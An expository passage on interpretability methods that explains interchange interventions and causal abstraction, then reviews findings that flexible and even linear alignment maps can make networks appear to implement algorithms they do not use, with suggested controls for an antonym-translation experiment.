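Decoding can show when the antonym is readable, but not whether the network uses it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss the interchange intervention, which fixes a variable at the value it would have had with a different input. They note that this is often called activation patching when applied to neural networks. They add an explicit algorithm that predicts the result of every intervention.

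An algorithm for addition might add the units, record whether to carry a 1, and then add the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a researcher replaces the first sum's carry with the second's, the algorithm gives 81 for the first sum. Neither sum has this answer, so copying the whole answer from one to the other could not produce it.

The antonym task allows a similar test. One prompt asks for the opposite of "hot" in Spanish, and the other asks for the opposite of "big" in French. Swapping only the second prompt's antonym into the first should give "pequeño", Spanish for "small". Swapping only the second prompt's language into the first should give "froid", French for "cold". If both swaps work, each variable can be changed without changing the other.

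*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind such tests. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if the two have the same counterfactual behaviour. Researchers report the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A network seldom stores a variable in a few dedicated neurons, so researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that gives the network's activation vector new coordinates. They apply φ to the vectors from both runs, swap some of the coordinates and apply the inverse of φ.

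Many researchers restrict φ to rotations, which assumes that each variable lies along certain directions. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Earlier work had failed to find sets of neurons for the intermediate judgments about each pair, but these judgments were found after a rotation.

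### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map φ, the test accepts almost any algorithm for almost any network. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, that any output is reachable from every layer, that the algorithm fits into the network, and that the network solves the task. If a layer's vector still identifies the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the intermediate variable and then construct a vector that leads to the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm, so the network can pass the test without following it.

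The experiments went beyond the theorem's assumptions. They used sentences like the "Mary and John" one and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. With a flexible map, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

How early or late a variable seems to occur in a network can depend on the map. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, swaps using rotations worked well in the first layers but much less well in the third, whereas swaps using flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. The rotation results alone might suggest that the network used the intermediate judgments early and not afterward.

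Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair first, the same method should work with arrows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have evidence that this requirement matters, since their flexible map did poorly on names that were not in its training data. They also found that simpler maps became sufficient as a language model learned the task, so a map's complexity is informative too.

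The general theorem no longer applies if φ is restricted to linear functions, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. Suppose a vector has a coordinate g that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and a coordinate n that makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. g has no effect on the verb. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n is always −1.

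Suppose the map now uses the coordinates u = g and v = n − g. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and v = 0. Replacing its u with the +1 from a sentence about a woman, while keeping v, gives n = u + v = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Replacing u with −1 in the sentence about a woman, where v = −2, gives n = −3, so the verb stays singular. Both swaps fit the absurd algorithm "use a plural verb after a feminine subject". The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that controls the output, although the network never connects them.

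They found such a map for this rule in a real language model, and another for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. There, swaps changed the tens digit as the addition algorithm predicts. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is not conclusive, because other components might have compensated. The map's geometry also suggested a spurious connection, because the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb number agreement, the two directions could coincide.

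These findings suggest some controls for the antonym experiment. The researcher should fit the map on one set of words, test it on others, and fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. The researcher could also check whether removing the dimensions that carry the antonym harms the translation.

With a map that passes, the researcher could also measure timing by swapping the antonym at each layer in turn. If the subtasks are stages, translation has not begun when the antonym is complete, so a swap at that layer should replace "frío" entirely with "pequeño". Later swaps should leave some trace of "frío", at least for a few layers. The last layer at which a swap has its full effect should therefore be 12 for easy antonyms and 15 for hard ones, however hard the translation is. In the cascade, by contrast, part of the signal for "frío" is already there when the antonym becomes readable.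 If translation starts at a fixed layer whether or not the antonym is ready, as in the race between token positions, the last layer at which a swap has its full effect should be the same for easy and hard antonyms.
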